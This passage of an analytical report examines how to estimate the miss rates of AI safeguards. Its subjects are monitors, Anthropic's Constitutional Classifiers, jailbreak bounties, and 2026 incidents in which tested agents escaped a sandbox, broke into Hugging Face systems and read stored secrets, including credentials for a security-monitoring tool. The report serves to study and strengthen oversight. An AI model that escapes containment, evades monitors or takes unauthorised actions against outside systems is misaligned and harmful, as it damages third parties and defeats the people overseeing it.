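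Severity affects which cases people report. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) draws on publicly reported AI incidents and warns that its data contain too few minor failures, because incidents in court documents and regulatory filings are severe by definition. Medical records have a similar bias. According to *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, people with milder whooping cough are less likely to get tested, and so less likely to appear in the official figures.

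Suppose two of every 100 misses are severe, and people report both of those but only 5% of the rest. The record will contain about seven cases, 29% of them severe, so it will understate how many misses there are and overstate how bad they usually are. Reporting also depends on whether users notice the failure. A user whose files disappear will probably notice within the hour, but a user may never find out that an agent copied files to an outside server, even though that failure may be worse.

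Reports also take time to arrive, a problem familiar to manufacturers who rely on warranty returns. Suppose a safeguard misses 100 dangerous actions every month. People report 40 of them in the same month, 30 in the next and 20 in the month after that, and never report the other 10. At the end of June, the record will show 90 misses for April, 70 for May and 40 for June. The safeguard will seem to have improved by more than half since April, although it still misses 100 actions a month. A new version released in June would look better than the old one for the same reason.

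### Verification bias

Suppose users report ten misses to the developer of the monitor in the first example. Adding these to the 400 confirmed cases gives 410 known dangerous sessions, of which the monitor caught 98%. This estimate is wrong because reviewers checked every flagged session, but the developer learned of a few unflagged ones only by chance. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who tested positive on a cheaper one, which makes the cheaper test's miss rate look too low.

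Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an invented cancer screening programme with 500 patients.

| Scan result | Patients | Patients who had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan missed five of 55 cancers, or 9%. But doctors took biopsies from 75% of the patients with abnormal scans and only 10% of those with normal ones. Scaling each group up to its full size gives 117 cancers, of which the scan missed 50, or 43%. The correction assumes that, within each group, the patients who had a biopsy were no more likely to have cancer than those who did not. User complaints about a safeguard badly violate this assumption because people complain only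 when something has gone wrong, so a developer cannot scale them up in the same way.

The correction is also unstable when it depends on very few misses. The corrected miss rate would be 23% if the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans had found two cancers, 13% if they had found one, and 0% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published research. A study of a test for cervical cancer reported that the test caught 100% of cases after correction, but a single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. In a heart disease study with 32 missed cases, seven or eight more or fewer would have moved the estimate of 65% by only about three points.

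A subtler version of the bias can occur even if somebody checks every case. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a diagnostic test will look too accurate if doctors confirm positive results with a better method than they use for negative ones. A developer would make this mistake by having engineers investigate flagged sessions while a language model skims the rest. If the language model shares the monitor's weaknesses, it will call many of the monitor's misses harmless.

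### Facebook's figures for hate speech

Two figures for the same safeguard can differ widely, as a 2021 dispute about Facebook shows. The company published a proactive detection rate for hate speech, which had risen from 23.6% to over 97%. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carried the opening of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes internal documents. According to these documents, a senior engineer estimated in 2019 that automated systems removed posts responsible for 2% of the views of hate speech, and another team put the figure at 3% to 5% in March 2021.

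Both figures can be right because they have different denominators. The proactive rate is the share of *removed* content that Facebook found before users reported it. The internal estimates are shares of all hate speech on the platform, including posts nobody removed. Suppose users publish 2,000 hateful posts. Automated systems find and remove 97, and staff remove three more after users report them. The proactive rate is 97%, but Facebook has removed only 5% of the hateful posts.

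The proactive rate can also rise without any improvement in detection. If staff in this example had removed 30 posts after complaints instead of three, the rate would have been 76%. According to the documents, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made its technology look more successful than it was.

Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, replied in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). He agreed that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", but argued that critics should judge the company by prevalence, which had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to about five views of hate speech in every 10,000 views of content. He also objected to counting only removals, because Facebook shows suspected hate speech to fewer people when its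 systems are not certain enough to delete it.

Rosen's objection is reasonable, since a post that hardly anyone sees does little harm. But prevalence in his sense measures the hate speech that people still see, which depends on both how much users write and how well the safeguards work, so it could halve because users wrote half as much. Rosen gave no competing estimate of the share removed. The internal estimates also have limits. Fox Business describes them as a share of posts in one place and a share of views in another, and does not explain how employees made them.

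Wei and colleagues show how the published kinds of figures could be combined to calculate the share of violating posts that a company catches. The company can estimate the total number of violating posts by labelling a random sample of posts, then divide the number of posts removed by that total. Facebook already labelled a sample of viewed content to measure prevalence. Wei and colleagues speculate that large platforms calculate the share caught internally.

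### Auditing unflagged cases

The same method works for an AI monitor. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reviewing flagged cases to estimate false alarms and a sample of unflagged cases to estimate misses. In the example with 1,000,000 transcripts, suppose reviewers read a random 10,000 of the 999,000 unflagged ones and find two dangerous sessions. Scaling up gives about 200 misses. The monitor caught 400 other dangerous sessions, so it missed about 200 of 600, or 33%, far more than the 2% estimated from user complaints.

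This estimate is imprecise. An exact 95% interval for two cases in 10,000 is 0.24 to 7.2 per 10,000, or about 24 to 720 misses among all the unflagged transcripts. The share caught could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 94%.

| Unflagged transcripts audited | Misses found | Estimated share caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 100% | 52% to 100% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 80% | 42% to 99% |
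| 10,000 | 2 | 67% | 36% to 94% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 57% | 31% to 87% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 67% | 56% to 77% |

The precision of an audit of 10,000 transcripts depends mostly on how many misses reviewers find. Even if they found none, the monitor might have caught only about half of the dangerous sessions. Narrowing the interval for the share caught to 20 percentage points would take about 100,000 transcripts, or more than 8,000 hours of review at five minutes each.

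Wei and colleagues found in simulations that stratified sampling reduces the amount of review needed. Reviewers sort the unflagged transcripts by a classifier's score and sample more heavily from the suspicious ones. Suppose 180 of the 200 misses are among the 20,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores. Reading 5,000 of those and 5,000 of the rest would estimate the number of misses with a standard error of 68, compared with 141 for a plain random sample of 10,000. A plain random sample would have to be about four times as large to do as well.

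This gain depends on the classifier giving most of its misses fairly high scores. If it instead scored 180 of the 200 misses as clearly safe, the same division of effort would raise the standard error to about 188, worse than plain random sampling. Those confident mistakes may matter most, since lowering the monitor's threshold slightly would not catch them. An audit should therefore always include a good number of low-scoring transcripts.

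Reviewers make mistakes too. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people read records of AI research projects, some of which contained deliberate sabotage. They flagged 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged records and 17 of 49 audits of harmless ones, a 45% miss rate and a 35% false alarm rate. These were hard cases, and the 104 audits covered only 22 different records, so the rates may not apply to other audits. At that false alarm rate, though, reviewers would wrongly flag about 3,500 of 10,000 harmless transcripts, and it would take a second, more careful review to separate any real failures from them.

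If reviewers overlook the same share of dangerous sessions among flagged and unflagged transcripts, the two errors cancel, and the estimated share of dangerous sessions that the monitor catches is still 67%. But flagged transcripts probably come with an explanation of what looked suspicious, which makes the danger easier to see. If reviewers found every dangerous session among the flagged transcripts but only 55% of those in the audit of unflagged transcripts, the best estimate of the share caught would fall to 52%.

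Random audits also require people to read the private work of users who have done nothing wrong. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked how to review system logs while preserving privacy. A developer could audit only users who have agreed to it, as Anthropic did when it compared flagged sessions in auto mode, but the resulting miss rate would apply only to users like those who agreed.

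### Planting cases in live traffic

A developer who plants 100 dangerous transcripts among those a monitor reads can count every planted case it misses. Those 100 cases give a narrower interval for the miss rate than an audit of 10,000 ordinary transcripts that finds two misses. As with tests before release, however, the result applies only to cases like the ones planted.

Planting test cases in live traffic is useful because it tests the whole process, including the human reviewers. If a monitor flags 90% of planted cases, a later filter keeps 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 75% of what reaches them, the process catches 54%. A developer who reports only the 90% leaves out the cases lost at the filter and in review.

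Repeating the test can show when performance changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a monitor may keep the same interface while changing which cases reach people, and recommends targeted samples after relevant system changes. Reviewers may change as well. The same work cites Bainbridge (1983), who observed that operators of automated industrial plants lose familiarity with ordinary operation, which they need when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that applying this to people who oversee software agents is an analogy, not a measured result.

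The choice of planted cases can bias the result. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested monitors that were each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In one group of harmful requests, the monitors caught more of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. For five of the monitors, the catch rate was 1.1 to 3.2 times as high on refused requests. Refused requests do little harm, so planting many of them would make a monitor look better than it is at catching the requests the model answers. The developer also has to remove planted cases from the field record, or they will inflate the apparent prevalence of dangerous behaviour.

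### Comparing two detection channels

If two channels find dangerous cases independently, their overlap gives an estimate of how many cases neither found. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to count cases of disease. The second channel's cases serve as a sample for testing the first. If the first channel also found half of them, it probably found about half of all cases.

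Write L1 and L2 for the number of cases each channel found and a for the number found by both. The estimated total is L1 × L2 / a. In practice, researchers often use Chapman's version, which is less biased in small samples:

N = (L1 + 1) × (L2 + 1) / (a + 1) − 1

Carmona and colleagues applied this formula to hepatitis A. Doctors reported 547 cases and laboratories reported 216, with 105 cases in both sets of reports. The formula gives an estimated total of about 1,121 cases, with a 95% interval from 985 to 1,258. The two systems together recorded 658 different cases, so about 463 appeared in neither.

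The method assumes that the set of cases does not change during the study, that researchers can match cases across both channels, that each case is equally likely to be found, and that the channels are independent. For safeguards, independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If the cases one channel finds are more likely to be found by the other, the overlap is too large and the estimated total is too small. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes how this could happen with deaths at work in Norway. If the police and the labour inspectorate know that a death was related to work, the doctor who examines the body has probably heard this too and will record the death as work-related.

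Channels can also overlap because some cases are easier for all of them to find. Both Catalan systems recorded a larger share of the cases among children under 15 than of those among older people. Estimating the two age groups separately gives 393 and 959 cases, a total of about 1,350, compared with 1,121 when all ages are estimated together. Carmona and colleagues do not add the two figures, and they describe their estimate as robust.

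They also report a check on independence that cannot detect a problem. They calculated an odds ratio, which equals 1 when two systems are independent, and found 0.99. But one of the four numbers in that ratio was their estimate of the cases both systems missed, which they had calculated by assuming independence, so the ratio would have been close to 1 even if the systems were not independent.

Data from two channels alone are not enough to properly test whether the channels are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason. Researchers can also combine sources that clearly depend on each other, as *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* did by merging two sets of official death records before comparing them with church records. Similarly, a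 developer with two monitors built on the same language model should probably treat them as one channel and look for a second, such as user reports.

### OpenAI's monitor of internal coding agents

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to review its employees' sessions with coding agents within 30 minutes of their end. The model has access to the whole conversation, including the agent's tool calls and chain of thought. In five months it reviewed tens of millions of sessions and flagged every session that employees had separately reported. It also found additional incidents that people might not have noticed.

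In capture-recapture terms, every case that employees reported falls in the overlap. If the monitor found M cases and employees reported E, the overlap a equals E, and Chapman's formula estimates a total of exactly M, which means no misses. The usual interval then has zero width, even if employees reported only one case. The exact upper bound for a test without misses is more sensible. If the reported cases were a random sample of all dangerous sessions, zero misses in 10 cases would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate was below 26%, and zero in 100 would show that it was below 3%. Tarre does not say how many cases employees reported.

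More reports would not help if employees mainly notice the cases that are easy for the monitor to catch. Suppose 1,000 sessions contain misbehaviour, obvious in 200 and subtle in 800. The monitor catches all of the obvious cases and a quarter of the subtle ones, for a total of 400, or 40%.

| How employees notice cases | Cases they report | Of these, flagged by the monitor | Apparent share caught |
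|---|---|---|---|
| They notice 10% of obvious cases and no subtle ones | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| They notice 10% of both kinds | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The monitor is equally good in both rows. OpenAI's result therefore supports a high catch rate only if the cases employees notice are no easier for the monitor to catch than the cases they miss. There is some reason to expect this to be partly true, because employees know what they meant to ask for and see the effects on their own work, while the monitor reads reasoning that employees may never open. But both would easily notice an agent that deletes the wrong files or argues with its user, and both could miss one that quietly leaves a flaw in a program. The result does rule out one kind of failure, in which the monitor misses what the agents' users find obvious.

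The other published figures do not establish the miss rate either. About 1,000 sessions triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because OpenAI's own staff had deliberately tried to provoke misbehaviour. Those attempts amount to planted cases, so OpenAI could calculate a catch rate by counting the ones the monitor failed to flag, but Tarre does not give that count. He reports that the monitor had a perfect score in a separate test on sabotaged code, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

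No real session triggered an alert at the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. If the monitor caught every such case, finding none in ten million sessions would show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below three per ten million. If it caught half, the limit would be six per ten million, and if it could not detect any, the lack of alerts would set no limit. Incomplete coverage adds a smaller uncertainty, because just under 0.1% of traffic, mostly from unusual or local set-ups, does not reach the monitor. That could amount to 20,000 sessions in 20 million, and they may differ from the rest.

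OpenAI says that it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic, and that doing so will take more targeted tests. A random audit would measure this directly, but people at OpenAI see only the sessions that appear problematic, a restriction the company defends as limiting human review. One compromise would be to ask employees to check a random sample of their own sessions. They would lose little privacy because they would be reading their own work, and the sample would include sessions in which nothing had seemed wrong at the time.

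## Misuse classifiers and agent containment in tests and in use

Users rarely report a safeguard's misses, but a developer can pay people to find them. Anthropic has done this repeatedly with Constitutional Classifiers, which it designed to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has also published figures from ordinary traffic, so outsiders can follow the classifiers from their first tests into use. A different kind of record appeared in 2026, when AI agents being tested reached real systems while safeguards built for released products were not running.

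### Tests on generated jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen requests and replies to block jailbreaks. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, in which 86% succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

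The 4.4% is the joint miss rate of Claude's own training and the classifiers. Claude alone refused 14% of the prompts, so the classifiers missed about 5.1% of the prompts Claude would have answered (4.4 divided by 86). The two rates are close because the test included many of the most effective known attacks, which Claude's training rarely stopped. Claude would presumably refuse far more plainly worded harmful requests, and the joint miss rate on those would be much lower than the classifiers' own miss rate.

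### What the first bounty bounded

Before that test, Anthropic had offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and none succeeded. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a seven-day demonstration to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline.

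The same success rate could have produced both results. By the rule of three, zero successes among 183 people shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.6% of similar people would succeed with similar effort. One success among the demonstration's 339 participants is a rate of 0.3%, well below that limit. If the true rate was 0.3% in both trials, a group of 183 had a 58% chance of finding no universal jailbreak, and a group of 339 had a 63% chance of finding at least one.

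The first result therefore put an upper bound on how often a typical participant would succeed, but not on the chance that someone in a large population would. That chance matters more for a universal jailbreak because the finder can share it. At a rate of 0.3%, about 30 in 10,000 people could find one.

A bounty's result also depends on how much effort participants put in. The first bounty's participants averaged about 16 hours each, though some surely spent much longer. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the four people who passed the demonstration each needed at least 33 hours, with a mean of 50. A null result from people who mostly spent less time than that is weak evidence about determined attackers.

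Other differences make the comparison rough. The demonstration graded each answer automatically, which gave participants faster feedback than a real attacker would have. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. The count of 339 includes only people who got past the first question, so the success rate among everyone who tried was lower. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later described the universal jailbreak as the result of a bug bounty, so readers could overlook that the original bounty had found none.

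### Refusal rates in production

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) compared four designs. The "exchange" classifier reads a reply along with the request that prompted it. The two-stage design adds a first classifier that uses less compute and selects which exchanges the more compute-intensive one should check. In the final design, that first stage is a probe of the model's internal activity.

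| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk attacks found | Found per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes the final design's 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is how much the refusal rate rose, in percentage points, when Anthropic added the original classifiers. That rise, measured on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, amounts to about 19 extra refusals and was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the final design would have refused in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, a sample of 5,000 would contain two or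 three refusals, too few to measure the rate well.

A fairer comparison uses the table, where Cunningham and colleagues put the last generation's refusal rate at 0.073%. The final design reduced that rate by about a third. Their version of the last generation may differ from the one Anthropic tested in 2025, which could explain part of the gap between 0.38% and 0.073%. The final design refuses more queries than either intermediate design. Its main advantage in use is that it needs only about an eighth of the computing power of the two-stage design.

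The production figure came from a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score real traffic without blocking anything. The rate could differ in live use because people whose requests are blocked may rephrase them and trigger more refusals, or stop asking.

Even so, the 0.05% refusal rate is useful evidence about false alarms. Anthropic's summary describes it as the rate for harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which would include real attacks. If every refusal were a mistake, false alarms would still affect only about one query in 2,000. Anthropic could narrow this estimate by having people read the refused queries, about 500 per million.

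Misses are much harder to count because they are among the unflagged queries. If the classifiers missed ten serious attacks in the same million queries, a random audit of 10,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including one. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about the classifiers' false alarms from the month of production traffic, but almost nothing about their misses.

### Whether the successor misses less

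Cunningham and colleagues use paid attackers to estimate how often the classifiers miss attacks. They count an attack as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of the eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The final design had the lowest rate of such attacks, with one in 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement is plausible, but these counts do not establish it. The attempts were also not independent, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between some of the trials.

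No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours. The first bounty involved more effort and also found none, but the public demonstration later overturned that result. In a closer parallel, the two-stage design's bounty produced no universal jailbreak, but expert attackers working outside the bounty later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's result did not apply to these experts, who may have been more skilled than its participants or had more time and better tools.

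### How Anthropic combined the evidence

In May 2025, Anthropic had to judge whether its safeguards met its ASL-3 standard, which its safety policy requires for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The ASL-3 report sets no target miss rate, because Anthropic thought that nobody could yet make confident quantitative statements about the risk. Instead, it argues that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would require a universal jailbreak. It adds that such jailbreaks are hard to find and that Anthropic would notice and fix a public one quickly.

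The evidence for the third step included the public demonstration, although it was run on different classifiers from the ones Anthropic planned to release. The planned classifiers were smaller and tuned to refuse fewer harmless queries, so they might have been easier to defeat. Anthropic therefore tested them on several more sets of prompts.

| Test set | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
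| VCT, a test of practical virology | 72.3% |
| Material from an internal biology trial | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks applied, giving 10,000 prompts | 99.7% |
| Effective attacks from an earlier bounty | 98.3% |

A reader could take the miss rate to be anything from 0% to 35%. The two public benchmarks leave out the most dangerous questions, so Anthropic neither expected nor wanted to block everything in them. The 99.7% comes from only 25 underlying questions, so it is much less precise than a rate from 10,000 independent prompts would be. The release candidate blocked more of the old bounty attacks than the earlier classifiers, which had blocked 93.1%. But participants had developed those attacks against an early version of the system, not the new classifiers.

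Anthropic's test of how well it could fix jailbreaks is closer to validation. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier attackers by date, trained a classifier on variations of the first half, and tested it on the second. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, while the false alarm rate on one set of biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Because the later attackers had not faced the retrained classifier, the test measures how well it handles attacks already under way but not how people would respond to the fix.

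The report also contains a forecast that could be checked against field records. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The share of days depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how long each works. If each works for ten days, a limit of one day in five allows about seven a year, and one day in ten allows fewer than four. Anthropic does not seem to have published a count of such days.

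A count of jailbreaks found in past deployments can support a forecast like this one only if there is also a measure of how many people were looking and how hard they tried. The count would still miss jailbreaks that people kept private. Anthropic planned to run its after-the-fact monitors on bounty participants' traffic, but the report gives no result. Because those participants are known to be attacking, the share of successful attackers that a monitor flags would estimate its catch rate, at least for people like them.

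Even a good field record needs a stated risk limit to compare it with. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues also argue that companies should verify safeguards over time because they may not perform as expected after release. Without a stated limit, a company can find that a safeguard performs worse than expected and still call the result acceptable.

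### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their sandbox and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Days later, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its tests had taken potentially harmful actions against real people and organisations.

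| Incident | Safeguards not running | How the testers learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Product classifiers, automatic review of actions, chain-of-thought monitors | OpenAI's security alert on 19 July | 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access, eight after the break-in began |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Product classifiers and monitoring | Review of old transcripts on 23 and 24 July | About three months or more for the earliest |
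| AI Security Institute | Some of the developers' cyber safeguards | The institute's own discovery | Probably up to three days |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack but did not know who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, and it said so publicly the next day.

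Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything. In one incident, an outside service's automatic checks ended the exposure after about an hour, long before Anthropic knew of it. The institute contained its incident within about an hour of discovery. The unsanctioned activity ran from 25 to 28 July, according to the institute's technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026). The attempts were unsuccessful.

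### What was containing the agents

The three tests differed in how they restricted the agents' access to the internet. OpenAI used a sandbox that it says it had tested and validated, and its agents defeated it. Anthropic and its testing partner thought their environment had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. The institute had allowed access deliberately, and Scientific American notes that the institute's agents did not break out of anything. Only OpenAI's case counts as a failure of a working containment barrier, because the other two tests had no working barrier to the internet.

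OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) does not report how many attempts the sandbox had resisted, so the sandbox's miss rate is unknown. A rate per attempt would also be misleading, because the agents shared what they had learned, much as people share a universal jailbreak.

The incident also shows how the failure of one safeguard could have spread to another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents were able to read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool. Axios does not report that the agents interfered with the tool, but anyone who treated the sandbox and the monitoring as independent would have overlooked that possibility.

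### Demand is not a miss rate

The incidents in these tests provide evidence about how often agents try something dangerous in particular conditions, but not about the miss rates of the classifiers and monitors that were absent.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of them led to unauthorised access, or about 4.3 per 100,000. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so the six provide less information than six separate incidents would. The rate would be much higher if it counted only runs in which the path to the internet was open, but Anthropic does not say how many there were. The review may also have missed cases, since nobody could read that many transcripts closely in two days.

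At the AI Security Institute, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs (8.2%), a rate almost 2,000 times Anthropic's. The institute counted failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted successful access. The institute's agents also had open internet access throughout. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some of the developers' safeguards were off because the institute wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

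Even within the institute's test, the models differed widely, which the average does not show. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore accounted for nine of the ten runs with such actions. If the test's runs were split equally among its seven models, at about 17 each, Mythos 5 took such actions in roughly half of its runs.

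OpenAI's account also suggests that demand on safeguards is likely to be high when agents face tasks they can't finish. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised channel during the incident. A developer who forecast dangerous behaviour from tasks that agents can finish would probably have underestimated it.

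After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure and found that ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The effect is large, but it again concerns demand.

Pan and colleagues cite these incidents in their work on reliability engineering, and they use accounts without denominators only to classify causes, not to calculate rates. The same limit applies to OpenAI's incident, but Anthropic and the institute published denominators. Readers can use these to calculate rates as long as they state the conditions that apply to each rate.

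### An alert that did not stop the test

One monitor worked, at least in part. On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to the agents. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In late May, a different team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious the behaviour was. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed the tests.

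A developer would record 27 June as a catch if it counted alerts, but as a miss if it counted dangerous activity that somebody stopped. The second count is the relevant one for estimating harm, and it depends on the staff as well as the monitor.

### Claims that the missing safeguards would have worked

OpenAI and Anthropic both say their usual safeguards would have helped. OpenAI tested this by running its automatic review system on some of the agents' records, and reports that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. It does not give the number flagged or the number examined. It also says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

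The second claim is weaker evidence than it appears. OpenAI says it used the investigation's findings to improve the monitor's ability to detect the behaviour seen in the incident. If the monitor behind the claim includes those improvements, testing it on the same incident is calibration rather than validation. A fair test would use either the version that existed in July or a new incident. The alert of 27 June also came well over a day before the break-in, so an earlier warning would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

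Anthropic states that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, but it does not describe a test of this. Anthropic could run the safeguards on the six transcripts. Even if they blocked all six, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be 39%, or 63% if each incident counts as one case. The claim may well be true, but testing it properly would require more cases.

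### What the laboratories changed

The clearest change was in which runs OpenAI monitors. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its Astra models, the rule covers every use with tools. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks while it added stronger controls.

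In the new system, detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

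The pause rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June, because uncertainty now leads to a pause. It also makes false alarms more disruptive. If OpenAI ran 100,000 monitored tasks a week and the system raised a false top-priority alert in one of every 10,000, staff would have to clear ten such alerts a week or pause the work. Those decisions would give OpenAI a good record of false alarms. The time limits do not help with missed incidents, since the clock starts only when the system raises an alert.

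Anthropic says it will expand its continuous monitoring of evaluation transcripts and check its testing partners' environments more rigorously. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also mentions a temporary halt in training.

Laboratories can also turn incidents into tests. After pausing the internal deployment of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI wrote new evaluations based on the failures it had observed. It reports that improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. This is the right kind of check, but readers would need the failure rates before and after to judge the size of the improvement.

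Developers can present such evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case limited to deployment would not have covered these incidents, which all happened during testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar gap, since it applies to the company's released models but only in some cases to those it uses internally.

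OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A safety case for training and testing would have to specify which runs the monitors cover, which escape attempts the sandbox has withstood, and how often staff stop a run after a genuine alert. It would also have to include how often the monitors miss misbehaviour that their developers had not already studied. Neither company's account of the incidents gives that figure.

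## Predicted and recorded failure rates in process plants and driverless cars

Engineers in the oil, gas and chemical industries have long compared reliability estimates for safeguards with field records. A plant's automatic shutdown system typically has a sensor that measures something such as pressure, a logic unit that determines whether to act, and a valve that stops the flow. The system rarely has to act, so a part can break months before anyone needs it. Driverless cars have a shorter history, but US companies must report the cars' crashes, so outsiders have a fuller record for them than for any AI safeguard.

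### How engineers assess a shutdown system

*Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), a handbook from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, classifies failures by their effect. A dangerous failure prevents a component from acting on a demand, as when a valve sticks open. A safe failure either shuts the plant down needlessly or leaves the component in its safe position. The same fault can be dangerous in one design and safe in another. Losing hydraulic pressure is dangerous if a valve needs that pressure to close, but safe if a spring closes the valve when the pressure drops. Claude Code's auto mode resembles the spring-loaded valve when it refuses an action because the server returned no verdict.

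Automatic self-checks detect some dangerous failures as soon as they occur. The others stay hidden until a demand or a proof test, in which staff operate the component to see whether it works. Write λ for the rate of undetected dangerous failures and τ for the time between proof tests. At time t after a test, the chance that the component has failed is about λ × t, provided that this number is small. The chance therefore rises steadily from zero to λ × τ just before the next test, and its average is half of that:

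average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × τ / 2

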